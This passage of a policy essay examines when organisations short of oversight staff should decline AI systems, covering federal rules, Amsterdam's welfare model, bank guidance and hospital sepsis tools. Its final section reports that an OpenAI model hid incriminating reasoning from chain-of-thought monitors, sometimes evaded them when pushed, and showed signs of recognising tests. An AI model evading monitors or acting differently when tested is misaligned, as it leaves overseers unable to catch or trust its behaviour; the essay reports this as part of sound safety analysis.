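The decision rule largely supports accepting an unreviewed system that makes fewer errors than people, at least when the amount of work and the harm per error stay the same. Driverless cars are the clearest case. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Putting a person in each car to watch it would be expensive and might prevent few of the remaining crashes.

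However, the amount of work may grow, as Naito warns. If AI triples the number of applications an agency receives while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. That increase is a good reason for caution when the extra cases bring little benefit, but a weaker one when they are people who would otherwise get no help, because the benefit to them counts as well as the errors.

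Software can also repeat the same mistake in many places, whereas different people tend to make different ones. A low average crash rate therefore does not rule out a weakness shared by a whole fleet of driverless cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

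The same problem can arise when many organisations use one system. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that adopting the same algorithm can benefit each organisation but leave them collectively worse off than if they had used less accurate, independent judges. The evidence that shared systems shut the same people out everywhere is disputed, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm increases this risk. An adopter should keep monitoring for repeated errors and keep the ability to stop the system, even if checking every output is not worthwhile.

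Naito also argues that accountability stays with people, and that a person who approves something nobody has verified is certifying a review that never happened. This is a strong argument against such approvals, but not against using a system that makes fewer errors, provided the adopter openly accepts responsibility for it and pays someone to hear complaints and correct mistakes.

An organisation can rely on a lower error rate only if it knows that the system achieves one in the organisation's own work. The small clinic with the X-ray tool cannot know this until someone qualified has tested the tool there.

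### When declining is correct

Declining is the right decision if any of these conditions holds:

- Every option that the adopter can staff, including use for selected cases, has a negative value under most plausible estimates.
- The people affected already get nearly as good a service without the system, so the improvement does not cover the cost of overseeing it.
- An undetected error could kill or ruin someone, and the adopter can neither catch such errors nor keep the system away from the cases where they occur. The exception is when going without the system would expose the same people to greater danger.
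- The adopter cannot find out how often the system fails on its own cases, even with outside help, and failures could do serious harm.

If the adopter expects to hire a reviewer or get test results by a definite date, it should wait instead of declining for good.

An adopter should not decline just because its coverage ratio is low or because it might be blamed for an unusual error. Declining is wrong if the adopter can use the system safely for some cases and gain enough to justify the oversight. It is also wrong if people would otherwise get no service and good evidence shows that the system's errors would harm them less than going without. If a short test could settle the question without putting anyone at serious risk, and the answer is worth the time and money, the adopter should run the test before deciding.

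## Applying the test in public agencies and banks

A written rule requires US federal agencies to stop using AI systems whose risks they cannot control. The rule appears in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually called M-25-21. The memorandum covers almost the whole executive branch, but it excludes national security systems, and its safety requirements do not bind the intelligence agencies.

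### What M-25-21 requires

The strict requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, health or access to benefits. The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, deciding who gets benefits, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can decide that one of these uses is not high-impact, but an official has to document this for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency has to publish a summary of its reasons.

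For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, if necessary by querying a vendor's product and observing the outputs
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the staff who operate the system
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
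- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

Agencies had a year to bring their high-impact uses of AI into compliance and then had to discontinue any that did not comply. They must also stop using a system whenever they cannot properly reduce its risks.

The impact assessment resembles the comparison of benefit and harm that an under-resourced adopter needs to make anyway. It must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and consider the effects of both using and not using AI. But the memo sets no minimum coverage ratio or detection rate, so an agency could comply even if its reviewer catches very few errors.

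The same memo also requires agencies to speed up AI adoption by removing "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and appointing a chief AI officer to champion it. An agency with enough staff can move quickly on low-risk uses and carefully on the rest, but a small agency may not be able to do both. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) gives the example of the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which works in an area where algorithms are highly contentious and was still developing its procedures for governing AI.

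### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on an inquiry to 28 agencies about the 3 April 2026 deadline for AI risk management. The agencies' responses and published inventories varied widely.

| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short; lists one high-impact use |
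| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
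| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs offers the clearest evidence that the rule made an agency stop anything. Labor's statement would be true even if no use had fallen short. The inventories are also weak evidence of compliance. Agencies write their own entries, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that some offices were unsure what to report, and a completed human-oversight field doesn't show that anyone catches errors.

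Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had by then filled in most of the missing information and retired two high-impact tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). One, in use since 2019, scored people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The other screened job applicants' résumés and had been in use only since January. Nothing in the inventory suggests that either tool was retired because of a shortage of reviewers.

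### Ways to avoid both complying and stopping

An agency that cannot meet the requirements can also reclassify the system so that they no longer apply. This is sometimes a fair correction. The systems the Department of Energy reclassified included two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and general office software is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassification is also tempting for an agency short of staff, because it removes all the requirements at once.

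Agencies commonly presume that an AI use is high-impact and then decide that it is not. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 such exemptions among about 3,600 reported uses. GovExec (2026) reports that agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, so there was about one exemption for every four high-impact uses.

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes one of the exempted AI tools, which extracts facts from reports about the safety of children the Department of Health and Human Services has released from its care. The department receives hundreds of these reports a day and attributes its backlog to a shortage of staff in the team that reads them. In 2024 it put a very similar tool in a category that required extra safeguards. It now argues that the current tool only extracts data and checks that forms are complete,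 so its output is not a principal basis for any decision. However, if the tool leaves out the one alarming sentence in a report, a team with a backlog may never check the original.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most AI used to evaluate job applicants is not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) explains OPM's reasoning that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. This reasoning depends heavily on the official's independence. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people who see an AI's answer first often don't judge independently, and the exempted agency no longer has to do the testing that could reveal this. Ben Green's criticism that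 human oversight lends legitimacy to systems it does not control applies almost exactly here.

OPM's condition also takes a lot of staff time to meet, because an agency can truthfully claim the exemption only for as many applications as its staff can review independently. Some officials already doubt that agencies have that time. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, who said that agencies "just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal access and monitor the network continuously. That may work for IT tasks where the main danger is an agent accessing the wrong system, but it would not reveal that an agent had wrongly rejected a job applicant.

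M-25-21 also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. In the July inventory, ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot" and deleted the entries on its safeguards. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds because a pilot on live cases is still a deployment.

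The last route is a waiver, which a chief AI officer can grant if meeting a requirement would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB and renew it every year. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in April. In one, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The wording is still a problem, because an agency with nobody to do a review could argue that requiring one impedes its operations, and the officer who decides is also responsible for promoting AI.

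A Homeland Security directive in effect since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

An agency may also report no high-impact uses because it is bad at finding them. The Small Business Administration reported none, and FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general called for better classification.

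### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam stopped a system after testing it more thoroughly than most adopters could. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers normally did this, and more than half of the investigations they prompted found no wrongdoing. An investigation can delay payments, and investigators can demand bank records or visit applicants' homes unannounced. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more real errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

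Its data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had claimed benefits before, and left out gender, nationality and age. The team chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect.

In the first test, the team ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The team also measured the caseworkers' errors, which adopters rarely do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. After the team changed the weight the model gave to different past cases, most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was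 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Whether a model is biased depends partly on how bias is measured. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the city's original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Among the applicants it flagged, however, the share flagged wrongly was higher for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch ones (33.3%). The two measures can give different results because the groups differ in how often an application merits investigation. Amsterdam chose the first measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated.

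In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, which reversed the bias in the first test. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but it would not obviously have removed the new bias.

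The accounts differ on how much the pilot could measure. According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city had no live comparison and had to rely on its earlier figures.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the project team had wanted about another year. He later said that a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Avoiding blame is a poor reason to abstain, but the pilot results justified stopping. The model led to more investigations without a clear gain in accuracy, so the city had no demonstrated benefit to weigh against the harm.

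The city estimates that it spent about €535,000 on the test, less than three months of the projected savings. That was good value, even though the test led the city not to deploy the model. A small town could hardly have afforded such a test. If it had bought the same model because of the early results, it might never have noticed that the bias had changed direction.

Stopping Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's old process fair. The city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that people treated stopping as if it were not a decision.

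### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan deployed an automated fraud system without this kind of testing. From 2013 to 2015, its unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud, and the software often made findings with no human involvement. According to the Pulitzer Center, 40,000 people were falsely accused. When the agency later re-examined 22,427 findings the software had made alone, it concluded that about 93% were wrong.

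Very little oversight would have revealed a failure on that scale. A caseworker who re-examined ten of those findings at random would, on average, have overturned nine. An agency that cannot spare someone for even that much work should not use software to accuse people of fraud.

### The duties of deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who gets essential benefits or a bank uses it to judge a person's creditworthiness. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

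Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

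An adopter with no suitable overseer therefore cannot lawfully use a high-risk system once these duties apply. But neither article requires the adopter to show that its overseers catch errors, or limits how many outputs one person may oversee. A benefits office could appoint one well-trained official to supervise 10,000 decisions a week and argue that it had complied.

Under the Act, a provider can exempt a system in a listed category from high-risk classification by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a model like Smart Check would probably not qualify.

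These duties were postponed and will now apply to adopters from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a benefits office without qualified overseers has to decide on other grounds whether to deploy AI.

### Validation and challenge in banks

Banks were checking statistical models long before the current wave of AI. The 2011 US guidance, known as SR 11-7, described validation as judging whether a model's method is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. It also called for "effective challenge" by people who are independent of the model's developers, know enough to find its flaws, and have enough influence to get them fixed. This standard is hard for a small bank to meet, because the person who understands the lending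 model may also have chosen it.

SR 11-7 came close to making abstention the default. A bank was supposed to reject a model whose flaws were too severe to fix. If it had too little data to validate a model before use, it was supposed to tell the model's users and add other controls.

The three main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a size almost no community bank reaches. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, smaller banks should consider whether the new guidance is relevant to them if they use many models or complex ones, or if they do business outside traditional community banking. The regulators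 also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

The new guidance covers the validation of products that banks buy from vendors, but it sets no enforceable standards. The community bankers' association ICBA reports in *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance* (2026) that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that they will criticise a bank when inadequate risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Supervisors may therefore act only after a weakness has become serious.

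The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, the products that vendors are now most eager to sell. The regulators plan to ask for information about these products, but for now, a community bank that wants an AI agent to assess loan applications has no model-risk guidance written for that purpose.

A small bank may be unable to validate even a simple model from its own results. Suppose it makes 500 loans a year and its model predicts that 2% of borrowers, or ten, will default. If 15 default, the model may be badly wrong, but even if it were accurate, chance would produce 15 or more defaults in about one year in twelve. A bank with 50,000 loans and 1,500 defaults instead of the predicted 1,000 would know at once that something was wrong. Hiring a statistician would not help the small bank, because it has too few loans. It would need evidence pooled from many similar banks. Without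 that, it should leave lending decisions to its loan officers or use the model only to sort applications for them to read.

### How far each regime makes abstention the default

| Regime | What happens if the adopter lacks oversight capacity | How it can go ahead anyway | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | It must discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet the requirements | Reclassification, pilot status or a waiver | Binding on agencies, but many exceptions are in their own hands |
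| EU AI Act | It may not use a high-risk system without competent overseers | The provider classifies the system as not high-risk | Not yet applicable |
| US bank guidance | It decides for itself, according to its size and risk | It needs no exemption, because the guidance is not enforceable | In effect, mainly for large banks |

M-25-21 has the strongest default now in force, because an agency breaks the rule if it does nothing about a non-compliant system. But the agency decides whether the rule applies, which weakens the default. The AI Act will give deployers fewer ways to avoid its requirements, and an outside authority can disagree with how a system is classified. A community bank gets the least help from its regulators, so its board will have to write its own rule if it wants a shortage of qualified staff to stop a deployment.

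## Applying the test in hospitals and clinics

Most US hospitals now use AI, but many have tested only some of it on their own patients. The best evidence is a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. About half of hospitals respond, and the person who knows most about each hospital's computer systems answers for it.

### What hospitals report

In 2023, 65% of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of deteriorating or missing an appointment. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of those hospitals had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the 61% and 44% figures count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

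ONC, the federal office for health information technology, also counts hospitals that tested only some models. Its figures for 2023 differ slightly from those of the earlier analysis.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
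| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |

By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Testing had become more thorough, but much of the apparent rise in the share of hospitals that tested, from 61% to 82%, comes from counting those that tested only a few models. Another 15% of hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested for bias. A hospital that reported testing could have done anything from a brief check to a full audit.

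The newest figures come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. In 2025, 81% of 2,203 hospitals used some AI, 69% predictive AI and 77% generative AI, mostly to draft notes from consultations. The survey questions had changed since the previous year, so the 69% for predictive AI is not evidence of a decline from that year's 71%. The analysis did not cover testing, so it cannot show whether testing kept pace with adoption.

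In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, and the gap had barely changed since the year before. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to test their models locally. The gap in use may be narrower for generative AI. After allowing for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and usually remote, were 8 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI but not clearly less likely to use generative AI.

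### Considered abstention or lack of means

The survey records whether hospitals use AI, but not why some don't. Its results therefore don't distinguish a hospital that evaluated a tool and rejected it from one that had no time to evaluate one.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) offers some indirect evidence of how hospitals decide whether to deploy AI. In 2024, 32% of hospitals had no plans to use generative AI in their records systems. Independent hospitals were about twice as likely as hospitals in a health system to have neither the technology nor plans to adopt it within a year. This difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors, including each hospital's records vendor and its experience with predictive AI. Nearly half of the customers of Epic, the largest vendor, already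 used generative AI, compared with 3% of the customers of one smaller vendor. Many hospitals seem to have used whatever their vendor made easy to use, so whether they used generative AI probably reflects little deliberate choice.

A minority of hospitals do seem deliberately cautious. These hospitals checked most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them afterwards. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, they were 12 percentage points less likely to have started than those that did only one of these three things. Everson and colleagues suggest that the careful hospitals had the skill to adopt generative AI but wanted more proof. Most were waiting rather than declining, as only 20% had no plan for the coming year, compared with 52% of hospitals that did none of these things for most of their models. Hospitals with the least practice in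 judging AI were therefore the most likely to go without it long term.

A hospital's own records could settle whether it chose to refuse a tool or lacked the means to test it. If it made a considered choice, it should have a note naming the product, comparing it with present care, giving the reason for refusing and stating what would reopen the decision. It would probably also have accepted some tools and rejected others. Researchers could also offer a group of hospitals free help with testing, then count those that adopt the tool as having lacked the means and those that test it and still refuse as having made a choice.

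### AI that comes with the records system

A hospital may get AI through its existing electronic records system without ever looking for it. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from the vendor of that system. The contract, data connection and staff screens are already in place, so declining to deploy AI can mean switching a feature off or leaving it off.

Hospitals can easily adopt AI without a formal decision. Hospitals that used AI reported an average of nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey, and those with models from their records vendor reported about two and a half more uses than similar hospitals without them. If each of nine uses needed the 75 hours a year that Stanford's team estimated for a repeat audit, they would take 675 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job. Scheduling tools need less, but a small hospital can still run out of oversight capacity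 by adding a series of tools that each seem minor.

A hospital can limit the problem by treating each feature as a separate purchase, even when it costs nothing extra. Before staff see the feature's output, somebody then has to name who will check the feature and who can turn it off.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows what a hospital can miss when it relies on the vendor's figures. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. It calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold.

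Researchers usually rate such a model by how often it ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in good time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. This figure is the closest to the model's actual benefit, because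 staff were already treating the other sepsis patients it caught.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the tool's shortfall in accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it.

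A careless local test could have repeated the mistake. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later Michigan study in which the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A hospital that ran only the first test would have missed that the model was mostly following the hospital's own doctors.

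A small hospital could not have relied on Michigan's result either, because the model's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. It did worse where patients were sicker, and Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the researchers suggest such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. A rural hospital that rejected the model because of Michigan's experience might have given up a useful tool.

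Conditions also changed quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Michigan was able to pause the alerts in April 2020 because nurses complained that there were too many and someone with the authority to act listened.

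Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and began recommending training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

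*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the old one in all four. But the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied the higher threshold could miss many patients whom a lower one would catch. Even at the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

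All four health systems had tuned the model to their own past patients, so the study does not show how the model performs without tuning. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### A small hospital's decision

An invented case can show what the decision would involve for a single hospital. An independent rural hospital has 25 beds and 5,000 emergency and inpatient visits a year, about 100 of which involve sepsis. Its records vendor offers the new sepsis model. The hospital has no data scientist, but a nurse responsible for quality can work on the model for four hours a week.

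If the model catches 60% of cases and one flagged patient in five has sepsis, it will flag about 300 patients a year, or six a week. At 15 minutes each, checking them will take an hour and a half a week, well within the nurse's time. If it performs as the old version did at Michigan, it will catch only 33 cases and flag about 870 patients. Checking them would take just over four hours a week, and perhaps seven of those 33 cases would be patients staff were not already treating promptly.

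The hospital cannot tell in advance which of these it will get, so it should not switch on the alerts yet. It can ask the vendor to run the model silently, with scores recorded but hidden from staff. Because this changes nobody's care, it is a test rather than a deployment. A hospital that has never used the model is well placed to do this, whereas the health systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study could not test both versions silently because they depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

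After six months, the hospital would have about 50 sepsis cases. The nurse and a doctor could check whether the score crossed the threshold in each case before anyone ordered antibiotics or a common sepsis test (a blood culture or lactate test). At half an hour per case, this would take about 25 hours. They should also read a sample of other patients' records, since staff may have missed some sepsis cases.

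If the model was ahead of the staff in 20 of the 50 cases, the true share could plausibly be between 28% and 54%, and even the lower figure would justify a trial of live alerts. If it was ahead in only three, the true share is probably no more than about one in six, and the hospital could reasonably leave the alerts off. The hospital could reconsider if the vendor or a larger hospital offered to tune the model on patients like its own.

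If the hospital does switch on the alerts, it has to keep its existing checks for sepsis. A model that catches 60% of the hospital's 100 cases a year gives no alert for the other 40, and a tired nurse may take the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis. Those patients could then get treatment later than they would have without the model.

The result would be different if staff could not recognise the model's errors from the records, or if the outcome occurred only twice a year. The hospital would then need outside help to make even a rough estimate.

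### What the guidance asks of a hospital

Besides local validation and monitoring, the 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI emphasises multidisciplinary governance teams, clear accountability, data protection and openness with patients, as Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. None of these is a test for when an organisation should decline to deploy a tool.

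The guidance implies that a hospital should decline to use a tool that influences clinical decisions if it cannot validate or monitor the tool, even with the vendor's help. The guidance would be more useful to small hospitals if it stated this explicitly, because hospitals have to draw the conclusion themselves.

Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks for health care AI tend to assume a large academic centre with specialists in data science, statistics and software. They propose a five-level scale, from ad hoc arrangements to leading practice, to help organisations judge where they stand and set a realistic target. A hospital at the lowest level might use its rating as a reason to start with tools for paperwork. They also gather recommendations from earlier frameworks, including a silent trial before full use and a way to stop using a tool after major errors. Both are easier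 for a small hospital to arrange than a standing committee of experts.

### Untested AI and unequal care

Researchers who worry about the gap between rich and poor hospitals disagree about what is most urgent. McDill reports that Nong, who led the study of the 2023 survey, emphasises the danger of using off-the-shelf AI without evaluating it. Some of the resulting harm is hard to see in individual cases. Hussein and colleagues cite an algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to measure their need and so wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than white ones.

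Gulamali and colleagues accept this danger but object to rules that simply require local validation. Hospitals that cannot validate a tool would have to go without it, while richer hospitals would keep improving their care. They want governments to help hospitals build the necessary skills before enforcing complex requirements.

Their argument is strong when a tool has proven benefits and the alternative is poor, as with some tuberculosis screening for patients who would otherwise wait. It is weaker when nobody knows whether the tool helps. A hospital that did without Epic's first sepsis model lost little and spared its nurses many false alarms, if the model would have performed there as it did at Michigan. Differences in how much AI hospitals use are therefore a poor measure of whether their patients receive unequal care.

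Delaying the validation requirement would also not protect patients in the meantime. A hospital that cannot test a clinical model should usually leave it off until it gets help with testing.

### Sharing the work of validation

Gulamali and colleagues propose providing help through a "hub-and-spoke" network. Hubs are organisations with expertise, such as large medical centres, universities, software companies and law firms. Spokes are community hospitals and clinics that lack it. A coordinating centre matches them, so a small hospital considering a sepsis model might get statistical help from one hub and legal advice from another. Several of the people proposing the network work for organisations that could become hubs, including Epic and the law firm DLA Piper.

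The spoke hospital still needs a project manager, people who can extract and analyse data, a clinician to lead the change and an executive to fund it. Outside staff can fill some of these roles. The hospital remains responsible for the tool's safety, so a network can reduce the oversight load but cannot take over all of it.

Health AI Partnership, a group of health care organisations and other experts, launched a pilot in 2024 with four community health centres and one community hospital in North Carolina. Two sites chose tools that draft clinical notes, two chose products from their records vendors and one chose an authorised medical device. The sites get individual advice and monthly sessions on good practice. An independent evaluation was under way but had no findings when Gulamali and colleagues wrote in October 2025.

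The best evidence comes from electronic records, an earlier technology that the US government funded regional centres to help small and rural practices adopt from 2010. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted them at least in part, compared with 58% of non-participants. Practices that signed up may have been keener to begin with, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the centres. The comparison also measures only adoption, and by that measure a network would succeed if it persuaded every small hospital to deploy an untested model. Gulamali and colleagues rightly want future programmes to measure safe and effective use instead.

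Small hospitals have too few cases to measure an AI tool's performance precisely. Training can't solve that problem, but pooling data could. The hypothetical rural hospital sees 50 sepsis cases in six months, enough to measure a catch rate of 60% to within about 14 percentage points. Ten similar hospitals would have 500 cases between them in that time and could measure their average catch rate to within about 4 points. One hospital would need five years to collect that many cases.

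However, an average can hide the model's failure at one hospital, as the spread from 0.54 to 0.72 in the nine-hospital network shows. A hub could write the analysis once, define sepsis properly and recommend a starting threshold. Each hospital would then run a short silent test to check whether its own results were far from the group's. This is much less work than a full validation. A hospital that could not manage even this test would have a sound reason to leave the model off.

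## Applying the test to release decisions at frontier AI labs

A frontier lab has the data, engineers and computers that a small hospital lacks, but it can still have too few resources to oversee its newest model. Its security, testing and monitoring have to be good enough for what the model can do, and each more capable model raises that standard.

### How a rich lab runs short

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how a model can evade monitoring even when the coverage ratio is at least one. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company meets that ratio by monitoring everything the model does internally, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating.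 When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The hypothetical clinic's nurses catch 80% of the errors in the 40% of replies they have time to read. OpenAI checks all of its model's work, but the share of problems it catches may be falling from one model to the next. Hiring more reviewers would not help much if the evidence is missing from what they read. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

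A lab's detection rate is also harder to measure than a clinic's. OpenAI's evasion tests resemble the planted errors a clinic might use, but a model, unlike a faulty draft, may behave differently if it recognises the test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for its November models, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition than GPT-6 Astra, so a good test score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

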